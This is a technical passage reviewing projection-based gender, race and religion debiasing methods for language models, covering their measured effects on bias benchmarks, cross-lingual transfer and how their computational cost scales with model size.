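On StereoSet, LLaMA starts with more measured gender bias than any of the smaller models, which score between 59% and 67%. Sent-Debias lowered LLaMA's StereoSet score by 2.9 points and its SEAT score by about a third, with almost no loss on the other tests. In the instruction-tuned version, it lowered the SEAT score from 0.90 to 0.43. It did less harm here than in GPT-2, where it also lowered the language-modelling score.

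Drechsel and Herbold call an improvement significant only if the confidence intervals before and after debiasing do not overlap. Sent-Debias meets this standard on SEAT but not on StereoSet, where the intervals are 69.44 ± 1.73 and 66.53 ± 1.79. The standard is stricter than an ordinary 95% test. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error of their difference would be the square root of 1.73² + 1.79², or about 2.5, so a fall of 2.9 would pass the ordinary test. The two scores also come from the same sentences, which usually makes the estimate of the difference more precise. The small improvement on StereoSet is therefore probably real, but LLaMA still prefers the stereotype in about two-thirds of the items.

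R-LACE and LEACE barely changed either bias score. Hiding gender from linear classifiers, as LEACE does, evidently doesn't necessarily change which words the model prefers, perhaps because the vectors move so little. INLP removes many more directions (Drechsel and Herbold trained 80 classifiers for LLaMA) and lowered both scores, though no more than Sent-Debias did.

The two methods that left the bias scores unchanged lowered SuperGLUE the most, by about 11.5 points each. SuperGLUE is an average over eight tasks, so with each method the task scores fell by about 92 points in total, through either drops on most tasks or a collapse on one or two. StereoSet's language-modelling score and GLUE both rose slightly. The damage did not recur in the instruction-tuned model, where R-LACE lowered SuperGLUE by only 0.05 points. Anyone who debiases a generative model therefore needs to test it on a range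 of tasks, since neither a general language score nor the result for a related model would have predicted this loss.

Averages over the seven models can hide such a failure. LEACE lowered SuperGLUE scores by 1.71 points on average, but nearly all of that drop came from the plain LLaMA.

R-LACE lowered GPT-2's stereotype score from 62.63 to 53.54, the largest fall of any method on that model. It also lowered the language-modelling score from 91.02 to 75.66. By the same coin-toss calculation as for Sent-Debias, a loss of that size would by itself lower the stereotype score to about 57.9, so randomness could explain roughly half of the improvement.

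GRADIEND combined with INLP gave the lowest stereotype score in the table, a fall of 9.4 points. This is far more than the two methods achieved separately, and the language-modelling score declined too little for randomness to explain it. The combination also lowered the SuperGLUE score by 9 points. Drechsel and Herbold ranked all the methods by their gender scores on StereoSet and SEAT, averaged over the seven models, with 1 for the best possible rank and 0 for the worst. The combination scored 0.88, INLP 0.67, Sent-Debias 0.60, GRADIEND 0.46, LEACE 0.36 and R-LACE 0.31. The unaltered models scored 0.17. These ranks don't reflect the size of the improvements or the damage to other abilities.

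### Race and religion in LLaMA

Sent-Debias had almost no effect on race in the plain LLaMA and a small one on religion:

| Measure | Race: original | Race: Sent-Debias | Religion: original | Religion: Sent-Debias | Religion: INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score | 65.06 | 65.02 | 66.44 | 63.80 | 64.71 |
| SEAT | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Language-modelling score | 92.42 | 92.39 | 92.42 | 92.44 | 92.42 |
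| GLUE | 45.86 | 46.38 | 45.86 | 45.82 | 48.14 |
| SuperGLUE | 54.46 | 54.85 | 54.46 | 54.29 | 54.66 |

INLP did not change the SEAT score for race either. The SEAT scores leave little room for improvement, since they were low to begin with and resampling may account for part of what remains. StereoSet is more informative here. LLaMA's race score of 65.06 is well above 50 and has a margin of error of one point, so a method that worked would have had a visible effect.

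The religion result is harder to judge, because StereoSet has fewer religion items and the margins of error are about 3.4 points. On its own, a fall of 2.6 points could easily be chance. But Sent-Debias brought the religion score closer to 50% in all seven models, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. If each result were an independent coin toss, seven out of seven would happen less than 1% of the time. The results are not independent, because all the models were scored on the same test, but the pattern suggests a small real effect.

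Self-Debias, which Meade and colleagues judged the strongest technique on small models, gave mixed results on LLaMA. For race, it worked better than either projection, lowering the stereotype score to 59.28, though the language-modelling score also fell to 90.14. For religion, it barely changed the stereotype score and cut the language-modelling score from 92.42 to 61.28, close to the 50 expected from random choices.

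GRADIEND's results suggest one possible reason why race and religion are difficult. GRADIEND produces a single number that should be near 1 for one group and −1 for the other. In LLaMA, the correlation between this number and the correct group was 0.99 for gender, but it averaged 0.89 for the three pairs of races and 0.83 for the three pairs of religions. GPT-2's averages were 0.98 for race and 0.99 for religion. Drechsel and Herbold attribute LLaMA's lower figures to its tokenizer splitting the group names, and they trained only on words that form a single token. This evidence is indirect, because Sent-Debias uses the group names differently. Splitting also cannot be the whole explanation, because race was difficult in BERT too, and BERT's tokenizer keeps most of these words whole.

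Three groups are also hard to represent with one number. In BERT-base, the GRADIEND network trained on Black and white terms often placed Asian terms on the same side as Black ones, as if it had learned to separate white from non-white. The religion networks placed Jewish and Muslim terms closer to each other than to Christian ones. So a method that equalizes two groups may leave the third unchanged.

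### A subspace from one language in another

A bias subspace estimated in English works in other languages only if the model represents gender, race and religion along the same directions in each language. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Aya Expanse in English, French, German and Dutch in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*.

When the researchers plotted Aya's vectors for 100 sentences in all four languages, the points grouped by language instead of by meaning. They therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, to give the four languages a common space. A single shared encoder reduces Aya's average vector for a sentence to 128 numbers. Each language has its own decoder, which turns these numbers back into a vector that Aya can use.

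The training data were 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each in all four languages. For a sentence with vector x in one language and y in another, the training minimises the sum of four errors:

L = error(x from x) + error(y from y) + error(y from x) + error(x from y)

The first two terms preserve the content of each sentence. The last two push translations towards the same point by requiring the compressed version of an English sentence to contain what the German decoder needs, and vice versa. After training, the points for the 100 test sentences overlapped with those of their translations.

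Peng and colleagues then applied INLP and Sent-Debias in two ways. They removed the subspace either from Aya's original vectors or from the compressed ones, which they then decoded. The test was a version of CrowS-Pairs in the four languages. These scores give the distance from the ideal 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion, with the subspace always estimated from English:

| Test language | No debiasing | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | Sent-Debias, original space | Sent-Debias, shared space |
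|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 | 11.39 | 10.00 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 | 16.11 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 11.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 | 16.11 | 7.78 |

In the original space, the English subspace hardly transferred to the other languages. Sent-Debias improved the English score by 2.8 points but the French score by only 0.8, and it did not help in German or Dutch. INLP made German and Dutch slightly worse. In the shared space, every score improved, and INLP reduced the Dutch score by 64%.

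Each score is based on 360 answers (three samples of 40 for each type of bias), so one answer changes the score by about 0.28 points. The English improvement with Sent-Debias in the original space equals about ten answers, and moving to the shared space adds only five more. The gains in the other languages are larger.

The experiment does not show that removing the subspace caused these gains, because Peng and colleagues do not report a control in which vectors pass through the autoencoder without debiasing. The autoencoder compresses a vector of several thousand numbers to 128 and then reconstructs it. This loses information, which could weaken the model's preferences for stereotypes along with all its other preferences. CrowS-Pairs has no language-modelling score that would reveal this damage.

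The scores are compatible with some damage. A model that chose at random would not score zero, because chance moves each sample of 40 away from 50%. It would score about 6.3 points if the distance from 50% is calculated for each sample and then averaged, or about 3.6 if the three samples are combined first. INLP's scores of 5.83 for Dutch and 6.67 for German are close to 6.3. The French score of 10.56 is clearly higher, so the model cannot have been choosing entirely at random.

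Another reason to expect damage is that the autoencoder learned from averages over whole sentences, while scoring a sentence requires a vector for each token. This difference would not matter for an orthogonal projection, which is linear, but the autoencoder is nonlinear and may reconstruct the vectors of single tokens poorly.

Peng and colleagues tested three GLUE tasks and found that performance changed by at most 1.3%, which suggests there was no severe damage. But a model can judge whether a film review is positive from fairly coarse information, while choosing between two similar sentences, as in CrowS-Pairs, may depend on details that the autoencoder loses.

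They also estimated the subspace from French, German and Dutch. The shared space again generally gave better results, but the best language for estimating the subspace was often not the one being tested, and English had no consistent advantage. The word lists may be partly responsible. The French gender list contains the English words "brother" and "sister" and several entries that pair "entrepreneur" with itself, which contribute no difference. The German list has far more occupations, such as Lehrer/Lehrerin (male and female teacher), than the English one. In German and French, such pairs also differ in grammatical gender, so the subspace may partly reflect grammar.

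Debiasing helped only in cases with substantial initial bias. Where Aya's original score was not significantly different from 50%, debiasing sometimes overcompensated and made the score worse. A second model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, showed similar trends in the cases with significant bias.

### Embedding models for search

Vectors from the embedding models behind search engines and chatbots that look up documents may matter most in practice. Kim and colleagues showed that a gender skew in these vectors carries over into a chatbot's answers, but there is little published evidence on whether subtracting a subspace would correct it. The results for LLaMA and Aya do not answer this question, because developers train search models differently, to place a query close to the documents that contain its answer.

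The nearest recent work applies projection to other kinds of model. *CatRAG* (2026) combines projection with document retrieval, but it projects the input vectors of the language model that writes the answer, not those of the search model. The subspace is chosen to keep occupations distinct while making demographic groups harder to tell apart. *CatRAG* also adds to the prompt a few retrieved passages that contradict the stereotype, so an improvement in the whole system would not show how much the projection contributed.

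Two other methods work on models that connect images with text. Like INLP, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses a series of classifiers to find the directions that predict a sensitive attribute, then projects those directions out of the finished embeddings. It then adds back a fixed "neutral" vector to keep the result similar to ordinary embeddings. An earlier method that replaced individual coordinates left information that a linear classifier could still use.

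*BioPro* (2025) estimates a gender subspace from 5,000 images of each gender and removes it from the embeddings a model uses to write captions. It applies the projection only when an embedding's "projection value" is below a threshold. A similar rule could help a search engine, which should treat "famous athletes" as neutral but keep the gender in "novels by women". The rule would have to distinguish such queries by their vectors alone, and *BioPro*'s success with photographs is weak evidence that it could.

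A direct test on a search model would be fairly simple. As with job advertisements and CVs, projecting one side of the comparison is enough, so the test could project the query vectors and leave the stored document vectors unchanged. It would need to measure the balance of men and women among the documents retrieved for neutral queries, and whether people who search for one group still find it.

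## How the computational cost grows with model size

Projection was computationally practical on LLaMA when data augmentation was not, mainly because it doesn't require training the model. The step that takes the most computation is running the model on the sentences used to estimate the subspace, and this computation is proportional to the number of parameters, N. The computation for the subtraction depends on the hidden size, D, which grows much more slowly than N.

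The operation counts below are derived from the structure of the models. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. Running times are measurements unless labeled as estimates.

### Running the model on the sentences

A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and its parameters are the numbers in them. To process a token, the model multiplies each of these numbers by a coordinate of some vector and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so n sentences of T tokens cost about

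2N × n × T operations.

This rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism, which increase the computation by a fraction of about T/(6D), or 0.7% for a 30-token sentence in BERT-base. But it includes the table of starting vectors, which the model looks up instead of multiplying. The table holds more than a fifth of BERT-base's parameters, so 2N overstates that model's computation by more than a quarter. This overstatement is smaller in most large models.

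Some of the largest models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token. For such a model, N in the formula should be the number of parameters used per token.

### Why the hidden size grows more slowly

In a standard layer, the attention mechanism has four matrices of size D × D. The rest of the layer has two matrices of size D × 4D. Together they hold 4D² + 8D² = 12D² parameters, so a model with L layers has

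N ≈ 12LD², and therefore D ≈ √(N / 12L).

With the number of layers fixed, a model with 100 times as many parameters has a hidden size only 10 times as large. Designers usually add layers too, so the hidden size grows even more slowly.

For BERT-base, with 12 layers and D = 768, the formula gives 85 million parameters. Xie and Lukasiewicz list exact totals of 109.5 million for BERT-base and 124.4 million for the small GPT-2, which has the same depth and width. Most of the parameters the formula leaves out are in the table of starting vectors, which is larger for GPT-2 because its vocabulary is bigger. For the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, with 28 layers and D = 3,072, the formula gives 3.17 billion. This is close to the actual total of 3.2 billion, but partly by luck, because LLaMA's layers differ from the standard design.

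### Finding, storing and subtracting the directions

PCA starts from n centred sentence vectors of D numbers each. The usual method computes their covariance matrix, a D × D table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Each of the D² entries is a sum of n products, so computing the matrix takes about 2nD² operations. A standard routine then finds all D components, which takes on the order of D³ operations.

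Projection needs only the first k components, and truncated methods avoid computing the rest. The simplest, power iteration, starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with ZᵀZv, rescaled to length 1, where Z is the table of centred sentence vectors. Each round stretches v most along the direction in which the sentence vectors vary most, so v turns towards the first component. A round takes about 4nD operations, so a hundred rounds take fewer operations than computing the covariance matrix whenever D is above 200.

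Storing the k basis vectors of the bias subspace takes kD numbers, where D is the embedding dimension. Projecting an embedding x takes about 2D operations per basis vector v to compute the inner product ⟨x, v⟩, and another 2D to multiply v by that product and subtract the result from x. The total is about 4kD operations per embedding.

Some programs combine the k directions into a single D × D matrix. This takes D² numbers to store and 2D² operations to apply, which is more work than applying the directions separately unless k is greater than D/2. If the projected vector goes straight into a linear classifier, the programmer can multiply the classifier's weights by this matrix once, in advance, so that the projection adds nothing to the running time.

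### A worked example

One of the original Sent-Debias experiments used 13,750 sentence templates. A male and a female version of each makes 27,500 sentences. At 30 tokens per sentence, the model processes 825,000 tokens. The table compares BERT-base with a model of 3.2 billion parameters, for k = 1.

| Step | Formula | BERT-base | 3.2-billion-parameter model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the sentences | 2NnT | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 29 times |
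| Covariance matrix | 2nD² | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 16 times |
| Finding the components | order D³ | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 64 times |
| Numbers to store | kD | 768 | 3,072 | 4 times |
| Projecting one vector | 4kD | 3,072 | 12,288 | 4 times |

The number of operations needed to find the components grows fastest, but it starts so small that it hardly matters. Encoding takes more than 99.9% of the operations in both models. Computing the covariance matrix takes about 1/(12LT) as many operations as encoding. This ratio doesn't depend on D or n, so a wider model or a longer list of sentences doesn't make PCA the bottleneck.

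If a graphics card sustained 5 trillion operations per second, encoding the sentences would take an estimated 36 seconds with BERT-base and 18 minutes with the larger model. A model with 70 billion parameters would take more than six hours at that speed and need several cards to hold it. Encoding time is proportional to the number of sentences, n, so using fewer saves time, but the Sent-Debias experiments suggest that more sentences sometimes improve the result.

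Once the bias directions are known, projection adds negligible computation. BERT-base needs about 6.6 billion operations to encode a 30-token sentence. Projecting the sentence's vector takes 3,072, or about one two-millionth as many. In the larger model, projection takes one 16-millionth as many operations as encoding.

### Projecting every token at every layer

Methods that project inside the network have more vectors to change. Removing k directions from every token after every layer costs 4kDLT operations per sentence. But each layer already spends about 24D² operations on every token, so the projection adds only a fraction of

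4kD / 24D² = k / (6D).

With k = 1, this is 0.02% for BERT-base and 0.005% for the 3.2-billion-parameter model. The relative cost falls as models get wider.

Estimating the directions can take more memory or computation. In the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, each layer's direction depends on the removals in earlier layers. A program can take all the sentences through the first layer, estimate and remove a direction, and then move on to the second, but it must store every token's vector between layers. For the 825,000 tokens in the example, that takes 2.5 gigabytes for BERT-base and 10 gigabytes for the larger model, at four bytes per number. Starting again from the first layer each time avoids the storage but multiplies the computation by (L + 1)/2, which is 6.5 for 12 layers and 14.5 for 28. Bhardwaj and colleagues used only two sentences, so they had neither problem.

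PCA also takes more computation if it uses every token's vector instead of one vector per sentence. Computing the covariance matrix then takes 2D² operations per token at each layer, a twelfth of the operations in the layer itself.

### Repeating the estimation

Fine-tuning moves the subspace, so the user has to encode the sentences again after each round. This takes much less compute than the fine-tuning. Training a model takes about 6N operations per token: 2N to make a prediction, 2N to carry the error back through the layers and 2N to calculate the change to each parameter. Encoding needs only the first 2N, so encoding 825,000 tokens takes as much compute as training on 275,000. The SNLI training set has about 550,000 sentence pairs, or nearly 14 million tokens at 25 per pair, so a new estimate adds about 2% to the compute needed for one training pass through it.

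Choosing the settings can take more computation than estimating the subspace. Dawkins and colleagues find their directions by running only a handful of inputs through BERT once. But they conclude that the best layer and weighting depend on the task, so developers need a separate set of examples to choose them. Dawkins and colleagues tested 74 projected versions of BERT on 10,824 occupation pairs. At about 15 tokens per pair, that takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 15 times as many as the encoding in the worked example.

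INLP trains many classifiers but runs the encoder only once, because every round uses the stored vectors. Training a linear classifier in each of R rounds, with E passes over the vectors per round, takes about 4nDER operations. With 80 rounds of 100 passes each, this comes to 6.8 × 10¹¹ operations for BERT-base and 2.7 × 10¹² for the larger model, or 0.4% and 0.05% of the operations needed for encoding, respectively. The classifiers may take up a much larger share of the running time, since many programs train them on a CPU and run the encoder on a GPU.

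### Measured times for A-INLP

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, timed a projection on the small GPT-2. Their method, Autoregressive INLP or A-INLP, adapts INLP to text generation. Before GPT-2 chooses each token, A-INLP projects the vector that represents the text so far and uses the result to calculate new probabilities, p̂, for the next token. It then mixes these with the original probabilities, p*:

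p = αp̂ + (1 − α)p*

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 the projection has its full effect. The user can fix α or let the program set it for each token. To set it, the program finds the likely next words that are also on a list of bias-sensitive words, and raises α if they lie far along the bias directions. The list comes from GloVe word vectors, which gave a more accurate subspace than GPT-2's own, so most of this step does not depend on the size of the language model.

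On StereoSet's religion items, A-INLP lowered the stereotype score from 58.02 to 49.98 and left the language-modelling score almost unchanged (88.46 before and 88.55 after). INLP without the mixing reached 50.16, but its language-modelling score fell to 86.64. Training the projection for twice as long gave both methods worse stereotype scores, 54.57 for A-INLP and 55.91 for INLP.

These are the measured costs on one Tesla P40 graphics card:

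| Cost | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with A-INLP |
|---|---|---|
| One-time preparation | none | 740 seconds |
| Generating a sentence (average length 25) | 1.12 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Memory during generation | 1,181 MiB | 1,231 MiB |

Generation became 8% slower and used 4% more memory. The preparation took as long as generating about 660 sentences with the original model. Liang and colleagues call the added time and memory during generation negligible, which is reasonable for most uses.

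The projection probably accounts for little of the slowdown. A-INLP applies it as a 768 × 768 matrix, which takes 1.2 million operations per token, or 0.5% of GPT-2's usual 250 million. Mixing the two sets of probabilities takes more computation, because the program must score all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary twice. The second scoring adds about 77 million operations, or 31%. Sent-Debias does not mix probabilities, so it does not need the second scoring.

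The measured slowdown was 8% rather than 31% because arithmetic takes up very little of the running time. Operation counts therefore predict running time poorly when a small model generates one token at a time. A P40 can perform about 12 trillion operations per second, so the 6.2 billion that GPT-2 needs for 25 tokens would take half a millisecond at full speed, but the measured time was 1.12 seconds. Most of that time evidently goes to other work, such as reading parameters from memory and starting many small calculations.

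Encoding alone also seems unlikely to explain the 740 seconds of preparation. Encoding the 6,000 pieces of text used for the classifiers would take only about four and a half minutes, even if GPT-2 took as long over each one as it does to generate a token. Training the classifiers (80 rounds for gender and 50 for religion) may account for much of the rest.

Finding suitable sentences also takes work, but the amount does not depend on the model. A search of 948,573 sentences found 15,162 usable for gender but only 1,176 for religion, and nearly half of the religion sentences contained "church". For religion, a lack of varied text may limit the method more than computing power does.

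Because Liang and colleagues timed only one model, their figures can't show how the cost grows with size.

### Comparison with retraining

*Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) sorts nine debiasing methods into three rough classes by energy need, without measuring their energy use. Sent-Debias and similar projections need little energy, though each extra round of an iterative method such as INLP adds slightly more. Further training of an existing model needs more, and may have to be repeated for every new stereotype. Training a new model on balanced text needs the most.

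The ranking matches the operation counts, but three classes are too coarse to show how large the differences are. Xie and Lukasiewicz report actual times. They ran data augmentation on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They updated every parameter in full fine-tuning. In the versions that needed less computation, they froze the original model and trained a small number of added parameters, for example in small modules called adapters.

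| Model | Full fine-tuning | Training only added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: time | about 6 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| BERT: memory | about 19 GB | 12 to 17 GB |
| GPT-2: time | about 7 hours | 5 hours |
| GPT-2: memory | about 18 GB | 15 to 16 GB |

For gender, the adapters had only 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of either model, but they saved no more than a third of the training time. Freezing the model removes only the 2N operations per token that calculate changes to its parameters. Training still has to make predictions and carry the errors back through the layers, so the total falls from 6N to about 4N operations per token. This would reduce 6 hours to 4 and 7 hours to 4.7, which is close to the measured times.

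For BERT-base, training takes a few hours, while the encoding for Sent-Debias takes an estimated half a minute. Both times are proportional to N, so projection should remain faster by roughly the same factor in larger models. Scaling the six hours of training by parameter count gives about a week for a model with 3.2 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of such a model would also need more memory than that card has, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each parameter.

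Using a smaller model would reduce all of these computational requirements, but it can also change the bias. Hessenthaler and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a model less fair. Developers who distill a model need to measure its bias again.

### Comparison with editing individual stereotypes

Model editing avoids retraining the whole network by correcting one association at a time. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editing method called FAST. It first finds the layer that contributes most to a stereotyped prediction by changing the group in the sentence, restoring the original vectors at one layer at a time, and checking how much of the stereotyped prediction returns. It then adds a small network to that layer and trains it to give the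 stereotyped and unstereotyped statements equal probability, while changing other predictions as little as possible.

These are the measured times for one stereotype on one RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Model | Parameters | Finding the layer | Training the added network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.11 billion | 0.83 seconds | 0.66 seconds | 1.49 seconds |
| Llama-2 | 6.82 billion | 24.57 seconds | 7.82 seconds | 32.39 seconds |

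Llama-2 has 62 times as many parameters as BERT but took only 22 times as long in total. The time to search for the layer should have grown even faster than the number of parameters, because Llama-2 also has more layers to test. The likely explanation, as with GPT-2 on the P40, is that small models leave much of a graphics card idle. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results suggest that running time can grow more slowly than the number of operations until the model is large enough to keep the card busy.

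These times are for correcting a single stereotype, and the study took 771 gender stereotypes from StereoSet alone. Editing them one by one in Llama-2 would take an estimated 100 minutes, even without repeating the search for the layer, although FAST can edit several at once. Projection takes the same amount of computation however many stereotypes there are.

The extra computation may be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues tested whether the models kept ordinary facts about social groups, such as that Christians commemorate the resurrection of Jesus at Easter. BERT kept 95.83% of the gender-related facts after FAST but only 70.83% after Sent-Debias. Its gender stereotype score on StereoSet was also lower after FAST, at 51.16 compared with 59.37. FAST lowered Llama-2's score from 66.28 to 55.70, and its score on reworded stereotypes by a similar amount, but the model kept only 78.57% of the facts.

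### Does embedding size matter more than parameter count?

Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024) claim in *From Prejudice to Parity* that the difficulty of debiasing a model's word embeddings depends on how many numbers each embedding contains, not on the model's parameter count. The softer version of Hard-Debias transforms the embeddings with a learned matrix. Their method, DeepSoftDebias, replaces that matrix with a neural network made of one or more blocks of layers. They say one block is enough for embeddings with fewer than 1,024 numbers, two for up to 2,048 and three for up to about 4,450.

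The claim makes sense for the debiasing step, because the added network, like PCA and projection, receives only the D numbers in each embedding. But producing the embeddings requires running the full model, and the amount of computation that takes depends on N.

The evidence that parameter count has no effect on the difficulty is weak, because models with larger embeddings usually have more parameters too. A better test would compare models with the same embedding size and very different parameter counts. One pair in the study gives the claim some support. Gemma 7B, with about 8.5 billion parameters and embeddings of 3,072 numbers, used two blocks, while a Qwen2 model with about 7.6 billion parameters and embeddings of 3,584 numbers used three. However, the researchers chose the number of blocks themselves and did not always follow their own rule. They used one block for GPT-2 XL, whose embeddings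 have 1,600 numbers, and two for Gemma 7B, although the rule would give it three.

DeepSoftDebias's computation also grows faster with model size than projection's does. Rakshit and colleagues used one block and 100 passes through the data for BERT-base, but three blocks and 300 passes for GritLM-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. If the matrices in each block grow with D², the training computation per word rises about 256-fold (a factor of 28 for the larger matrices, multiplied by 3 for the blocks and 3 for the passes), while the computation needed to subtract one direction rises only about fivefold.

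It is unclear whether the extra computation removes more bias than Sent-Debias does. The study reports StereoSet scores of 50.00 for gender and 49.8 for race, much closer to the target of 50 than its figures for Sent-Debias. But its own scores come from Mamba 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, while the Sent-Debias figures match the Bias Bench results for BERT. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and report the computing time for each.
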